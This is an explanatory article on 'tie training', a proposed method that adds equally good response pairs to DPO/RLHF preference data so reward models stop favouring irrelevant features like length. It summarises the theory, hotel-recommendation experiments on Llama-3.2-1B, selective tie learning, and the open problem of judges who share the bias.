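The work so far mostly uses ties to stop a model from learning differences that don't exist. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a July 2026 blog post by Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, proposes using ties to remove something the model has already learned from clear pairs. The post is based on the paper *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026).

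Tie training is meant to correct a reward model that has learned to score irrelevant features, such as length, highly because good responses often share them. It adds pairs of responses that are equal in true value but differ in these features. Each pair is either given a random winner or included twice, with each response winning once.

Suppose a score is the response's quality plus 0.4 times its length in paragraphs. Two equally good responses that differ in length by five paragraphs then have scores that differ by 2. Training on balanced labels pushes this difference towards zero, which requires lowering the weight on length. Changing the weight on quality wouldn't affect the difference, because the responses are equally good.

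The theorem that tie training reduces reliance on irrelevant features makes several assumptions:

- The log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt, and only the weights change.
- Changing the irrelevant features alone never changes people's preferences.
- Score differences stay small enough to approximate the logistic function by a straight line.
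- The two responses in a tie match exactly in their relevant features, and the winner is random.

It also needs bounds on the features and weights, a regularity condition, and a limit on how far the pairs met after training differ from the training pairs. In the simplest case, where the irrelevant features are uncorrelated and equally variable, a share $f$ of ties multiplies the size of the irrelevant weights by at most

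$$\frac{(1-f)\,\lambda_0}{(1-f)\,\lambda_0 + f\,\sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the mean squared difference in an irrelevant feature between the responses in an ordinary pair, and $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity for ties. With 25% ties, the weights fall to at most 75% of their former size if the two are equal, and to 38% if $\sigma^2$ is five times as large.

Moya and colleagues also prove that ordinary DPO "generically" gives weight to irrelevant features, even with unlimited data. The exception is when labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward is a weighted sum of the relevant features. DPO is then a correctly specified logistic regression, and with unlimited data it adds no weight to the irrelevant features. The general result matters when the model's features capture the true reward imperfectly, so that irrelevant features help to predict the winner.

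They tested the method on small neural networks and on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel. Irrelevant details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, were strongly correlated with quality in training. The tests kept, removed or reversed that correlation:

| Training | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
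|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ strongly in irrelevant details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on pairs like those in training barely changed, so the two models would have looked equal on an ordinary held-out test set. But the policy's choices under the reversed correlation improved by more than 22 points. Oddly, the tie-trained model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, so the test sets may also differ in difficulty.

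Without ties, the neural networks' accuracy under a reversed correlation was about 25%, and adding more clear pairs did not improve it. When ties made up 25% of the pairs, accuracy reached about 70%. As in the hotel test, the options in each tie were only approximately equal, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on exact equality.

Some ties affect training much more than others. A tie has no effect when the model already gives both responses the same score, because the slope $\tanh(d/2)$ is then zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects the ties whose two responses the model scores furthest apart. With 500 ties selected this way, accuracy under a reversed correlation was 92.1% on a hotel task, compared with 74.6% for randomly chosen ties. On a second task, where safe responses usually contained more emojis during training, it was 68.4%,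 compared with 59.3%.

In these experiments, the researchers made the ties themselves by swapping a hotel's irrelevant details or deleting emojis. The same selection rule could backfire with ties that annotators declare. When annotators call two responses equal but the model scores them far apart, the model may be wrong, or the annotators may have missed a real difference.

### When the judge shares the bias

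Commenters on the blog post raised a harder version of the same difficulty. The irrelevant feature a developer most wants to remove may be how good a response looks to a fallible judge. To build the right ties, someone would have to find responses that are equally good but don't look equally good, and the only available judge confuses looking good with being good.

For example, suppose a judge unknowingly adds 0.5 to the value of any long answer. The judge will call a tie between a long answer with a true reward of 1 and a short one with a true reward of 1.5. Balanced labels on such pairs train the reward model to add 0.5 for length too. That is a large improvement if the model previously added 2, but it introduces the bias if the model previously added nothing.

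One commenter suggested using careful judgements to find the ties and quick ones for the rest of the data. If careful judgements track quality more closely, the tied responses would still differ in the features that mislead a quick judge, and training on them would make the model rely less on those features. The post's authors agreed, and accepted that training on ties can't make a model better than the most careful judgement available. Moya and colleagues also leave open how to construct ties at scale, and neither paper tests the method on natural preference data.
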